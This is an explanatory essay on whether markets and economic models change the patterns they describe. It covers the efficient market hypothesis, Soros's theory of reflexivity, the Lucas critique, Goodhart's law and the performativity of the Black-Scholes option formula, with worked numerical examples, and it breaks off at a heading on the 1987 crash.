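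The problem makes it easy to defend the hypothesis against contrary evidence. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a finding that the returns on cheap shares were no more variable than those on expensive ones, which suggests that risk did not explain the gap in returns. A defender can answer that variability is the wrong measure of risk. The survey replies that anyone can explain any pattern by a risk that nobody can observe, and calls such explanations "empirically empty". Better evidence comes from what happens once a pattern becomes widely known. Extra returns that are a payment for risk should continue, because investors still dislike the risk, whereas traders should remove those that come from a pricing mistake. Researchers have since measured how far patterns in share returns fade after publication.

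Another difficulty is that prices can be hard to forecast and still be badly wrong, a point the survey credits to the economist Lawrence Summers. If a share with a fundamental value of $100 trades at $130, and the gap closes by 2 per cent a month, the expected fall in the first month is 60 cents, less than half of one per cent of the price. That fall is almost impossible to see if the price normally moves by about 5 per cent a month. Even if the gap stayed that wide, an investor would need nearly forty years of monthly data to be reasonably sure that it was pulling the price down. A trader who bet on the fall would take a large risk for a small expected gain each month, so the mispricing could last for years.

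If pricing mistakes of this kind were common, returns over several years should tend to reverse. Fama and Kenneth French found such reversals, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.4 between successive three-to-five-year returns from 1926 to 1985, but the pattern disappeared when they left out 1926 to 1940. Sixty years contain only twelve separate five-year periods, so neither result is strong evidence. The tests that best support the hypothesis show that easy profits are rare, but they provide much less evidence about whether prices are close to fundamental value.

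### Why forecasting models stop working

Successful market forecasters attract imitators, which makes their success hard to sustain. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that forecasters constantly search for patterns and move prices when they trade on them, so a stable pattern is unlikely to last long and will "self-destruct" once many investors find it. The paper defines efficiency relative to the forecasting models, search methods and information available to traders at the time. Returns can therefore be predictable until enough traders have the means to notice.

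Timmermann and Granger's definition changes what counts as evidence against efficiency. If a researcher with a modern computer finds a rule that would have made large profits in 1975, that does not show the 1975 market was inefficient, because no trader could have found the rule then. A fair test has to restrict the researcher to the data and methods of the period. But the definition still faces the joint-hypothesis problem, because it needs an assumption about how investors price risk (*How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, 2025).

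Some patterns stay hidden partly because there are so many possible ones. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ups and downs over ten days and more than a billion over thirty, but a century has only about 25,000 trading days. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) argues that the time needed to search for patterns grows exponentially with the number of days considered, so people who find one should profit until it is widely known. One of its examples is a tendency for some shares' prices to follow those of others, which economists described in 1990 and later researchers found had disappeared.

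A back-test, which applies a trading rule to old prices to see what it would have earned, is therefore an unreliable guide to what the rule will earn in future. The old prices come from a time when few people, if any, were using the rule. If the record shows a price of $100 before each rise, many traders using the rule would have pushed the price above $100 before most of them could buy. Searching for rules also produces false discoveries. If a worthless rule has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, about 50 out of 1,000 worthless rules will pass, and a researcher who reports only the best of them will seem to have found a rule that works.

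When traders discover a pattern and trade it away, they also make statistical models that assume stable relationships less reliable. Suppose that throughout the 1980s shares rose an extra 0.4 per cent in the month after some signal, and that traders discovered this at the start of 1990 and removed the effect. A model that treats 1980 to 1999 as one period will estimate the effect at 0.2 per cent, which is wrong for every month in the sample. Timmermann (2007) argues more generally in *Elusive Return Predictability* that investors' search for good forecasting models changes the process that generates returns. Forecasters can restrict their models to recent data, but having fewer observations makes the estimates noisier.

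*Model Uncertainty, Thick Modelling and the Predictability of Stock Returns* reports that predictability found in data for 1959 to 1992 weakened considerably once the rest of the 1990s was included. Goyal and Welch (2006), in *A comprehensive Evaluation of Equity Risk Premium prediction*, tested models that forecast how much more shares will earn than safe assets, and concluded that the models would not have helped an investor decide when to buy. Both results fit the view that traders removed the patterns, but the patterns may also have been chance findings.

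### Who pays for the research?

If prices reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to gather it. An investor who spent $50,000 a year studying companies would get the same return as one who bought shares at random, less the $50,000. Investors would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect the information it had provided. The first person to resume research could then earn a great deal. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) concluded that prices cannot reflect all information when it is costly to gather.

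They proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium" instead. In their model, some traders pay to learn part of what a risky asset will return, and the rest see only its price. Informed traders buy when they learn good news, so the others can infer something from a high price. They can't infer everything, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price and they can't separate the two causes. Traders keep buying information until the informed are no better off, after paying for it, than the uninformed. Suppose, in a much simpler market, that research earns a total of $2 million a year, split equally among the firms that do it, and costs each firm $50,000. With 10 firms, each gets $200,000 and more will join. With 100 firms, each gets $20,000 and some will leave. The number settles at 40, where the profit from the remaining mistakes in prices just covers the cost of finding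 them.

In their model, extra noise in the supply of the asset makes the price less informative at first, which raises the reward for research and draws in more informed traders. In the worked example, the new traders exactly offset the noise, and the price ends up as informative as before. Cheaper information, by contrast, makes prices more informative.

Fama accepted the main point, writing in 1991 that the extreme version of the hypothesis was "surely false" and that a more sensible version has prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey compares the two versions using the returns of managed funds. Under the extreme version, managed funds would match the market before expenses, and under the cost-based version they would match it after expenses. US mutual funds in the 1980s came close to the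 cost-based prediction. But funds in the 1950s and 1960s earned about 1 per cent a year less after expenses than their risk warranted, and US pension funds in the 1980s trailed the market by 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year even before fees. These results make it hard to argue that professional investors easily beat the market, but they also don't support the idea that the returns from research just cover its cost.

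### Adaptive markets

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist Andrew Lo suggested in *Frontiers of finance* (1999) treating markets as evolving ecologies, in which trading strategies compete as species compete for food. Lo named his version the adaptive markets hypothesis in 2004. On this view, a profitable strategy attracts followers until they have used up the profit, and then some lose money and leave. Investors use rules of thumb and revise them after losses, so their rules may work badly when conditions change suddenly. A pattern can therefore return once the traders who had been removing it have gone, whereas the simplest version of the efficient-market argument implies that it should not.

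Some evidence suggests that the predictability of returns varies with market conditions. Pesaran (2010), in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, found that the correlation between one day's return on the S&P 500 index of US shares and the next was −0.015 from January 2000 to August 2007. When he extended the sample to August 2009, which added the financial crisis, it was −0.068. That correlation still explains less than half of one per cent of the variation in daily returns, so few traders would have made much money from the change. His explanation is that investors' mistakes mostly cancel out in normal times, as Muth supposed, but that in periods of euphoria or gloom investors make the same mistakes, and prices can then move far from their efficient-market levels.

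The adaptive view is more realistic about investors, but it is harder to refute because it allows patterns both to fade and to return, which fits almost any record. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which conditions will bring a given pattern back.

### What can still be forecast

Even highly efficient markets can leave much to forecast, such as the size of price movements. Fama noted in 1970 that large daily changes tend to follow large changes, but that the direction seems random. Pesaran's figures for the S&P 500 from 2000 to 2009 show the same contrast. The correlation between the sizes of consecutive daily returns, ignoring their signs, was 0.26, and some correlation persisted for more than 120 trading days. Traders remove a forecast rise by buying early, but they can't remove forecast turbulence this way, since it doesn't indicate whether to buy or sell. They can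 buy options, contracts that gain value when prices swing widely, but option prices then rise to reflect the forecast.

Forecasts of risk premiums can also remain accurate after publication. A risk premium is the extra return that investors require for holding something risky, and it may be higher in a recession, when many people are worried about their jobs. An economist could correctly announce that shares will earn 6 per cent a year more than bank deposits over the next decade if investors were still too worried to buy, since anyone who acted on the forecast would have to bear the risk.

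Trading does not directly remove patterns in series that nobody trades, such as unemployment, rainfall or a company's profits. Someone who expects unemployment to rise next spring cannot buy it now and sell it then. A forecast that a company's profits will double may be right but useless to an investor, because the share price has already risen. The hypothesis requires many good forecasts of this kind, because prices could not reflect future profits if nobody could predict them.

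In the opening example, trading moved the share's price towards its value of $110 without changing that value. That is a reasonable assumption when a company has already signed a profitable contract, but less so when it needs a high share price to raise money, win customers or borrow.

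## Soros's view: prices and the facts they reflect change each other

George Soros, a Hungarian-born American investor, based his theory of financial markets on cases in which a price affects what it is meant to measure. As a student in London in the 1950s, he read Karl Popper and agreed with him that human knowledge is always imperfect, although his economics course assumed that buyers and sellers have perfect knowledge. He later made a fortune running a hedge fund and published his theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In a 1994 speech, *The Theory of Reflexivity*, he told economists that markets cannot value the future correctly because "they help to shape it".

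### Two functions that interfere

Soros's fullest academic statement of his view is the essay *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, which the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published in 2013 with replies from economists and philosophers. It starts from two principles, which Soros together calls the human uncertainty principle. The principle of fallibility is that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. They can know individual facts, but their overall picture is biased, inconsistent or both. The principle of reflexivity is that people change the situation by acting on these imperfect views.

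Soros distinguishes two functions of thinking. The cognitive function is to understand the world, and causation runs from the world to the mind. The manipulative function is to change the world to one's advantage, and causation runs the other way. *The Soros Lectures* (2010) contrasts the statement "It is raining", which is true or false whatever people think, with "This is a revolutionary moment", which can become true if enough people act on it.

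Each function needs an independent variable, something that stays fixed while the other adjusts to it. An investor who values a share from the company's earnings needs earnings that do not depend on her valuation. A manager who uses the share price to decide how much to invest needs a price that does not depend on the decision. When both happen at once, earnings and the share price depend on each other, so neither is fixed. Soros concludes that the facts no longer provide an independent test of what people believe, and that the outcome is uncertain.

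A circle of this kind does not always make the outcome uncertain, however. The economist Robert Solow, reviewing *The Alchemy of Finance*, doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, as The New York Review of Books recounts. Simultaneous equations describe quantities that depend on each other, and they often have a definite solution. Say investors pay ten times a company's earnings per share, and each extra dollar on the share price adds 5 cents to those earnings, because the company can raise money more cheaply:

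price = 10 × earnings per share

earnings per share = 0.50 + 0.05 × price

The only solution is a price of $10 and earnings of $1. If enthusiasm pushes the price to $20, earnings rise to $1.50, which justifies a price of only $15. At $15, earnings are $1.25, which justifies $12.50, and the price slides back towards $10. The $10 price is a fixed point of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani described.

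The outcome is different if the effect of the price is stronger. Let each extra dollar add 12 cents, so that earnings per share are −0.20 + 0.12 × price. A price of $10 is still a fixed point, but a price of $11 produces earnings of $1.12, which justify $11.20, then $11.44, then $11.73. The price moves away from $10 because each extra dollar raises the justified price by more than a dollar. Soros calls a process that closes the gap between views and reality negative feedback, and one that widens it positive feedback. (In the sense defined earlier, feedback is positive in both of these examples, since a higher price always raises earnings.)

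Solow's equations can therefore describe a runaway boom, but they leave out how investors would come to know the equations. Beinhocker (2013) emphasizes this gap in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*. People keep revising their picture of the economy, which is too complicated for them to do so reliably. He notes that models with rational expectations already include causation in both directions but omit these limits on knowledge. Soros overstates the point when he writes that there would be no reflexivity without fallibility. In Muth's crop market, expectations and prices affect each other even though growers are right on average. Fallibility matters because it can make the result unpredictable.

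### How a wrong price can change the facts

Behavioural economists, who study common mistakes in judgement, also think that investors misprice assets. In the lecture *Financial Markets* (2009), Soros says that they cover only half of the process, because the wrong price can also change the earnings it should reflect.

His clearest cases involve companies that issue overpriced shares, a practice he calls equity leveraging. Take a company with 1 million shares that earns $1 million a year, or $1 a share. Similar companies sell for ten times earnings, so its shares are worth $10, but investors expect rapid growth and pay $20. The company issues 500,000 new shares at $20 to buy an ordinary firm that also earns $1 million a year and costs the usual $10 million. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.5 million shares, or $1.33 a share. Earnings per share have risen by a third, although neither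 business earns more than before. If the shares had sold for $10, the company would have had to issue 1 million of them, and earnings per share would have stayed at $1.

Investors who mistake this for ordinary growth will keep paying 20 times earnings, and the company can buy another firm the same way. The table assumes that each firm the company buys earns as much as the company does at the time and costs ten times earnings.

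| Purchases so far | Shares | Yearly earnings | Earnings per share | Price at 20 times earnings | Value at 10 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | $1 million | $1.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| One | 1,500,000 | $2 million | $1.33 | $26.67 | $13.33 |
| Two | 2,250,000 | $4 million | $1.78 | $35.56 | $17.78 |
| Three | 3,375,000 | $8 million | $2.37 | $47.41 | $23.70 |

The investors who first paid $20 were wrong, because the shares were worth $10. But after three purchases the shares are worth $23.70 even at ten times earnings, so a sceptic who forecast a return to $10 would also be wrong. The gain came at other people's expense, including the owners of the third firm, who gave up a business worth $40 million for 1.125 million shares that are worth about $26.7 million at ten times earnings.

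The company cannot keep this up, because each purchase must be twice as large as the one before. The tenth firm would have to earn $512 million a year. When the purchases stop, earnings per share stop growing, and investors lose their reason to pay 20 times earnings. If that happens after the third purchase, the price halves to $23.70 even though profits have not fallen.

American conglomerates, companies that bought businesses in unrelated industries, grew partly in this way in the late 1960s. They used their highly priced shares to buy firms with cheaper shares, which immediately raised their own earnings per share (Financial History, 2026). Soros dates the turning point to one conglomerate's failed bid for a large New York bank. The bank was Manufacturers Hanover according to Soros, but Chemical Bank according to The New York Review of Books. In the fall in share prices that began in December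 1968, the Dow Jones index lost 37 per cent and the conglomerate Gulf & Western lost 85 per cent, according to Financial History.

Soros found the same mechanism in the American mortgage trusts of the early 1970s, which raised money from shareholders and lent it to property developers and buyers. If a trust has $10 million of loans and 1 million shares, it has $10 of assets per share. If it then sells another million shares at $20 each, it has $30 million of assets, or $15 per share. Assets per share have risen only because the new investors paid more than $10 a share.

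### Loans that improve the borrower's figures

Lending can also change the facts that lenders rely on. In the 1970s, banks lent large sums to governments such as Brazil's and judged the safety of these loans by ratios such as a country's debt to its yearly output. Soros argues that the banks treated these ratios as objective measures when their own lending was improving them.

A country that owes $20 billion and produces $100 billion a year has a debt-to-output ratio of 20 per cent. If banks lent it another $5 billion and output stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 25 per cent and the banks might hold back. But if the loans paid for a building boom and strengthened the country's currency, output measured in dollars might reach $130 billion, and the ratio would fall to about 19 per cent. The banks would then feel safe lending more. If they stopped lending and output fell back to $100 billion,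 the ratio would jump to 25 per cent.

Lending improves this ratio only if output grows by a larger percentage than debt. Soros says the ratios of countries like Brazil did improve, but his 2009 and 2013 accounts give no figures. He says the lending boom ended after the US central bank raised interest rates to stop inflation, and that the borrowers fell into crisis in 1982. He sees the same mistake in property lending, where easy credit raises the value of the houses that secure the loans.

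### Keynes's beauty contest

Soros counts John Maynard Keynes among those who recognized part of the idea before him. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will choose, knowing that they are guessing too. Similarly, an investor who thinks a share is worth $100 may pay $120 if she expects to sell it for $130 next month. Keynes thought investors had little else to go on, because knowledge of what a railway or copper mine will earn in ten years "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing" (quoted in Davis 2013, *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*).

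In Soros's theory, a company can use the popularity of its shares to become more profitable. The votes in Keynes's contest, by comparison, determine who wins but do not make any face prettier. A price that rests only on guesses about other people's guesses can collapse and leave the company as it was, whereas a conglomerate comes out of its boom owning businesses it could not otherwise have afforded.

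### The course of a boom and bust

Soros thinks that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In the conglomerate boom the trend was rising earnings per share, and the misconception was that this growth did not depend on the share price. The bubble starts when the trend and the misconception reinforce each other, and Soros divides what follows into eight stages:

| Stage | What happens |
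|---|---|
| 1 | Earnings start to rise, but few investors notice |
| 2 | Investors notice, and their expectations strengthen the trend |
| 3 | Earnings or confidence falter, which tests the boom |
| 4 | The boom survives, and a new setback in earnings no longer shakes investors |
| 5 | Expectations run further ahead of earnings until investors recognize their mistake |
| 6 | In a "twilight period", people keep buying although they no longer believe |
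| 7 | The trend turns down and prices crash |
| 8 | Pessimism goes too far, earnings steady and prices partly recover |

Booms tend to be slow and busts fast, largely because of borrowing. Suppose an investor buys $200,000 of shares, half of it with borrowed money, and her lender will not let the loan exceed 75 per cent of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 40 per cent, they are worth $120,000 and she can owe at most $90,000. To meet the limit, she must sell $40,000 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan. Her sale pushes the price down further, which may force other borrowers to sell. Nothing comparable forces people to buy during the boom. Soros does not expect this asymmetry in currency markets, where he sees long swings in both directions.

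According to Soros, the order of the stages is predictable but their length and strength are not. The model also gives no way to tell in advance whether a boom will survive a test. Soros thought the 1997–98 financial crisis in Asia and Russia would end a much larger credit boom, and in his 1998 book he forecast the imminent collapse of the world economy. But governments rescued the system and the boom continued. Skidelsky (2001), in *The World on a String*, reports that Soros later admitted he had not foreseen the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund.

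Soros says that most of the time the many influences on prices roughly cancel, which he calls near-equilibrium conditions, and he accepts that statistical rules work well then. In far-from-equilibrium conditions, one self-reinforcing process overwhelms the other influences, and rules based on ordinary days can mislead. The two pairs of equations for the share price show one way to make the distinction precise, since the price returns to $10 in one case and moves further and further from it in the other. Soros has not said how to find the boundary in a real market, so it is often clear only afterwards which conditions applied.

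### Whether economists already knew it

Resch (2000) recalls in *Die Krise des Globalen Kapitalismus* that *The Economist* mockingly challenged future students of Soros's ideas to find anybody who had ever denied that perceptions affect events and events affect perceptions. Christopher Neely of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis made the complaint in more detail, pointing out that economists had already studied fads, trend-following and markets with more than one possible equilibrium, and that Soros admitted he had never bothered to study the theories he was attacking.

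Soros replies that he is claiming more than the obvious point critics attribute to him, that biased opinions affect prices. He claims that prices can then affect the earnings, debts and output that should determine them. This is a fair answer to *The Economist* but a weaker one to Neely, because models with several equilibria can include that second step. In *Reflexivity and equilibria*, Guala (2013) argues that standard theory can describe Soros's feedback loops perfectly well, but that in practice investors and economists don't always have the information to tell where the equilibria and tipping points lie. This makes Soros's theory less revolutionary than he wanted. But it also means that an economist with the right model might be unable to forecast a boom or its end, which is much of what Soros says about markets.

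Davis thinks economists have neglected another part of the theory, which is that investors learn from a crash about themselves as well as about prices. Someone who thought she could stand a loss of 30 per cent may find that she cannot, and invest differently from then on. Standard models usually treat preferences as fixed, so they omit this change.

### Whether it can be tested

If the efficient market hypothesis is valid, Soros said in 2009, "mine is false-and vice versa". But both theories could be false, and because he thinks self-reinforcing booms happen only occasionally, long periods of efficient-looking prices are not evidence against his theory. In his 2013 essay he accepted that both are pseudo-scientific by Popper's standard, which requires that a theory could fail a test. One problem is that a test has to start from the same conditions each time. Nobody can observe people's thoughts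 directly, but if the conditions leave them out, the same facts can lead to different results because people think differently about those facts.

It is also hard to name a price history that would contradict the boom-bust model, because the model can explain an early collapse as a failed test and a continued boom as a passed one.

Beinhocker is more hopeful, because he distinguishes forecasting from prediction. A forecast is about the future, while a prediction is anything that follows from a theory, including facts about the past that nobody has yet checked. Darwin could not forecast which species would evolve, but his theory predicted that very old rocks should contain fossils, and scientists later found them. Soros's theory also makes predictions, for example that a conglomerate's earnings per share should have grown faster than the combined profits of the businesses it owned, and that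 this growth should have ended when its share price fell. Researchers could check both in company accounts.

Davis and Beinhocker also see evidence against efficient markets in "fat tails", meaning that very large price changes are much more common than a bell curve implies. On a bell curve, a change of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three, but in share prices the difference is far smaller. Davis attributes this to trading, which gradually changes the companies and markets, so that past price changes are not repeated draws from one distribution. He suggests that prices may follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so frequent that it has no average.

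Fat tails are real, but they are weaker evidence than this suggests. Samuelson's theorem concerns the average of the next price change and allows large changes to be common. A Cauchy distribution would be a serious problem for the theorem because it has no average, but most estimates find share returns less extreme than that. News that arrives in bursts could also produce fat tails without feedback from prices to profits.

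In *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg (2013) propose a compromise they call imperfect knowledge economics. Their models leave partly open how people will change their forecasts, which allows for errors and new ideas that nobody can assign probabilities to. Such a model might imply that prices will swing away from their usual levels for long periods without predicting when a swing will end. These looser predictions are harder to refute, but Soros welcomed the approach as one way to make his ideas more rigorous.

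### Bacteria and trading programs

Soros originally restricted reflexivity to situations with thinking participants, and used this restriction to separate the social sciences from the natural sciences. Beinhocker's definition doesn't mention thinking. A reflexive system needs something with a goal, ways to perceive and act on its surroundings, and an internal model that connects perception to action. A thermostat has simple versions of all of these, but its internal model never changes. Beinhocker therefore adds that the internal model must adjust with experience and that the system must be complex. He counts both a bacterium swimming towards sugar and a market of automated trading programs as reflexive.

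The bacterium is a doubtful case because Harel's account requires agents that act on beliefs, and it is hard to say that a bacterium believes anything about the sugar. Trading programs matter more for forecasting. A program that predicts a price rise and buys shares can help cause the rise even if no human trader expects it.

In a postscript to his essay, Soros agreed that reflexivity should not belong exclusively to the social sciences and that his sharp division between the social and natural sciences could do more harm than good in the long term. He still wanted to keep the division for a while, to weaken the influence of rational choice theory on economics.

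### Predicting an unpredictable market

Soros holds that financial markets are inherently unpredictable, but also that his theory gives better predictions than the efficient market hypothesis. He explains how both can be true by drawing on his work as an investor. He forms a hypothesis about where a price should go and compares it with the market price, which reflects the expectations of other investors. A large gap is a chance to profit. If the price then moves against him, he reconsiders, and either accepts the loss or decides that the market is wrong and increases his bet.

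This method does not require accurate forecasts. Suppose a share costs $100, and the investor estimates a 60 per cent chance that it will rise to $130 and a 40 per cent chance that it will fall to $80. If those odds are right, he gains $10 on average (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20), although he loses money two times out of five. His estimate only needs to be less wrong than the market price.

His results are still weak evidence for the theory. As Publishers Weekly noted, the first edition of *The Alchemy of Finance* presented his fund's trading as an experiment, but a trader can succeed through quick reactions, good information or luck. Losing trades are also hard to learn from. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Reflections on Soros* that a failed bet, like a failed test of market efficiency, counts against several assumptions at once without showing which one was wrong.

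Soros's losses show that correctly predicting a market's direction can help little on its own. In 2008 he correctly expected markets to fall, but his positions were too large to survive the swings, and several times he had to reduce them at the wrong moment. He also reports that his approach worked in markets where he could trade cheaply but failed in private companies, whose shares are hard to sell. An investor stuck with a company for years needs a better forecast at the start than one who can sell quickly and so can be wrong often.

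## The view that models and policies alter the patterns they rest on

In Soros's examples, a share price changes the earnings it is supposed to reflect. A government can change a statistical pattern in much the same way, by basing a policy on it. In the 1960s many economists thought that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. They called this relation the Phillips curve, after A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 had compared almost a century of British wage changes with unemployment. The big forecasting models of the time included the relation, and in simulations higher inflation lowered unemployment permanently.

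In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such simulations give no useful information about a new policy, however well the models forecast. The equations describe decisions that people base on their expectations, and those expectations depend on the policy in force, so a new policy changes the equations. Lucas said that little of this was new and credited Muth, among others, but the argument became known as the Lucas critique.

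### Inflation and unemployment in two equations

Lucas worked with output, but the argument carries over to unemployment. Measure everything in per cent and suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

expected inflation = average inflation under the current policy.

Only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. A baker sees the price of bread before she knows what is happening to prices in general. If bread goes up by 6 per cent when she expected 2, she may hire an assistant because she thinks people want more bread. If she expected 6, she carries on as before.

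Suppose inflation has varied between 0 and 4 per cent for years, with an average of 2. An economist plots the data and finds unemployment of 7 per cent when inflation is 0 and 5 per cent when it is 4. All the points lie on the line unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The government wants unemployment of 4 per cent, so it raises inflation to 6 per cent, as the line implies it should.

| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
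|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year under the old policy | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| First year of the new policy | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Once people expect 6 per cent | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Government tries again with 10 per cent | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The policy works for a year. Then people adjust to it, and the country has higher inflation and the same unemployment as before. This happens once people notice that prices are rising faster, whether or not they have read the economist's forecast.

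The 0.5 in the first equation can change too. In Lucas's model, suppliers ask how much of an unexpected rise in their own price reflects demand for their product, and how much is general inflation. Their best guess for the first part is the fraction

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance (a measure of spread) of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, suppliers treat 80 per cent of a surprise as real demand. If an erratic policy raises σ² to 12, they treat only 25 per cent of it that way, and the same surprise has less than a third of its former effect. A government that relies on surprises makes them weaker.

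### Good forecasts from an unreliable model

Lucas did not dispute that the forecasting models of the day had a good short-term record, but he pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them by hand. If an equation's forecasts had been too high for several quarters, they lowered the next ones by the average error. In the example above, a forecaster who did this would soon be predicting 6 per cent unemployment again without knowing why the line had moved. Such forecasts can be accurate for the next few months even if the model behind them is useless for choosing a policy.

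The errors can be large. Economists had estimated how much equipment firms would buy in response to a tax credit, assuming that firms expected the credit to last. But when a government offers a temporary credit to fight a recession, firms hurry to buy before it ends. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gives.

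Lucas argued that economists can still predict the effects of policy if the government follows a stable rule that people understand, because they can then estimate how decisions depend on the rule. They can't do this when the government acts case by case. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

Historical evidence supports Lucas, with qualifications. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, George Alogoskoufis and Ron Smith used annual data up to 1987, starting in 1857 for Britain and 1892 for the United States. They found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. These shifts could have had other causes, such as the world war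 that also began in 1914. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Olivier Blanchard studied the US central bank's change of policy in October 1979 to bring down inflation. He found substantial evidence of a direct effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. Bond traders may have revised their expectations faster than the people who set wages. The critique shows that a relation can shift, but how soon it shifts has to be measured.

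### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, described a related problem in 1975, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Bank had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and hoped to use it to control the growth of money, but it broke down in the early 1970s. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

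Suppose yearly spending has always been £500 billion when bank deposits were £100 billion, and a central bank limits deposits to limit spending. Banks respond by offering accounts that work like deposits but fall outside the official definition, and customers move £20 billion into them. Deposits drop to £80 billion and the central bank appears to have met its target, but people still spend £500 billion.

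Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that covers several mechanisms, whereas the Lucas critique is an argument about one of them. In the deposit example, the banks only have to find a way round the limit, and nobody's expectations about the economy need to change. In Lucas's tax example, the standard estimate failed even though the government was not trying to control any statistic. Lucas also proposes a remedy, which is to model how decisions depend on policy. Goodhart's law is only a warning, and it needs the word "tend" because some relations survive being used for control.

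### Economic models as tools

Sociologists have made a broader claim, which covers models used by anyone. The French sociologist Michel Callon wrote in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He included accounting and marketing in economics. The British sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed the idea for finance in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). The title adapts the economist Milton Friedman's description of economic theory as an engine for analysing the world, but MacKenzie meant an engine that changes the world.

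Both writers call this performativity, a term based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's "performative" utterances, which do something instead of reporting it, such as "I apologize". Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, objects to this use of Austin's idea. Saying "I apologize" is itself the apology, but a formula changes prices only if traders use it and their trades have an effect. A claim that a formula changed prices therefore needs evidence of that causal link.

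MacKenzie classifies uses of economic models by their effects. Traders may use a model for show and do what they would have done anyway. In Barnesian performativity, using a model makes economic processes more like the model's description of them. MacKenzie named it after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied facts that exist because people treat them as facts, as a banknote is money because people accept it. Counterperformativity is the opposite effect, in which using a model makes economic processes less like its description.

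These resemble self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts, but MacKenzie wanted new terms for two reasons. Merton's term, "self-fulfilling prophecy", suggests a belief in people's minds, but people also build models into software, rules and routines, which can affect prices even when their users doubt the model or have never heard of it. The term also suggests that the belief was originally false or arbitrary, which MacKenzie did not want to imply about the theory of option prices, his main example.

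### How the option formula works

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what a call should cost, and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, published his own derivation of it.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90 when a call option on it expires. If the strike price is $100, the call will pay either $20 or nothing. A trader takes an interest-free loan of $60, adds $6.67 of her own, and buys two thirds of a share for $66.67. If the share rises to $120, her holding is worth $80, and she has $20 after repaying the loan. If it falls to $90, her holding is worth $60, and she has nothing left. She has copied the option for $6.67, so the option should cost that much, however likely the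 share is to rise. If it sells for $8, she can sell the option, buy the copy, and keep $1.33 whatever happens.

Black, Scholes and Merton did the same for a share whose price moves continuously, so the trader must keep adjusting her holding. Their formula needs the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. Traders can look up all of these except the volatility. They can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce the option's actual price, which is called the implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same date should have the same implied volatility.

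### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern market of its kind, opened in the year the formula appeared. Its early prices did not fit the formula well. Black and Scholes had already tested the formula on an older, informal market in New York and found that option sellers tended to get more than it implied. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that a student of Scholes's found even larger gaps in early Chicago prices. Athenarium's essay *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, which repeats figures from MacKenzie's work with Yuval Millo, reports that call options were perhaps 30 to 40 per cent too expensive at first, and that the typical gap was under 1 per cent by 1986.

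MacKenzie gives several reasons for the improvement. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders. If a sheet valued one option at $3 and another on the same share at $5, and they were trading at $4 and $4.50, a trader would sell the first and buy the second, pushing both prices towards the sheet. The formula also gave sellers a way to limit their risk, so they were willing to accept lower prices.

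The market came to resemble the Black-Scholes model, which assumes that trading costs nothing and that traders can borrow freely at the risk-free interest rate. These assumptions were very unrealistic in 1973. But regulators later let options dealers finance their share holdings entirely with borrowed money if those holdings stayed close to the amount the formula prescribed, so the formula helped make one of its own assumptions true. The formula also made options respectable. American officials had long suspected that options were a form of gambling, but the exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that he never heard the word "gambling" applied to them again after Black-Scholes. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it, rather than because it had discovered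 an existing pattern.

### The crash of October 1987

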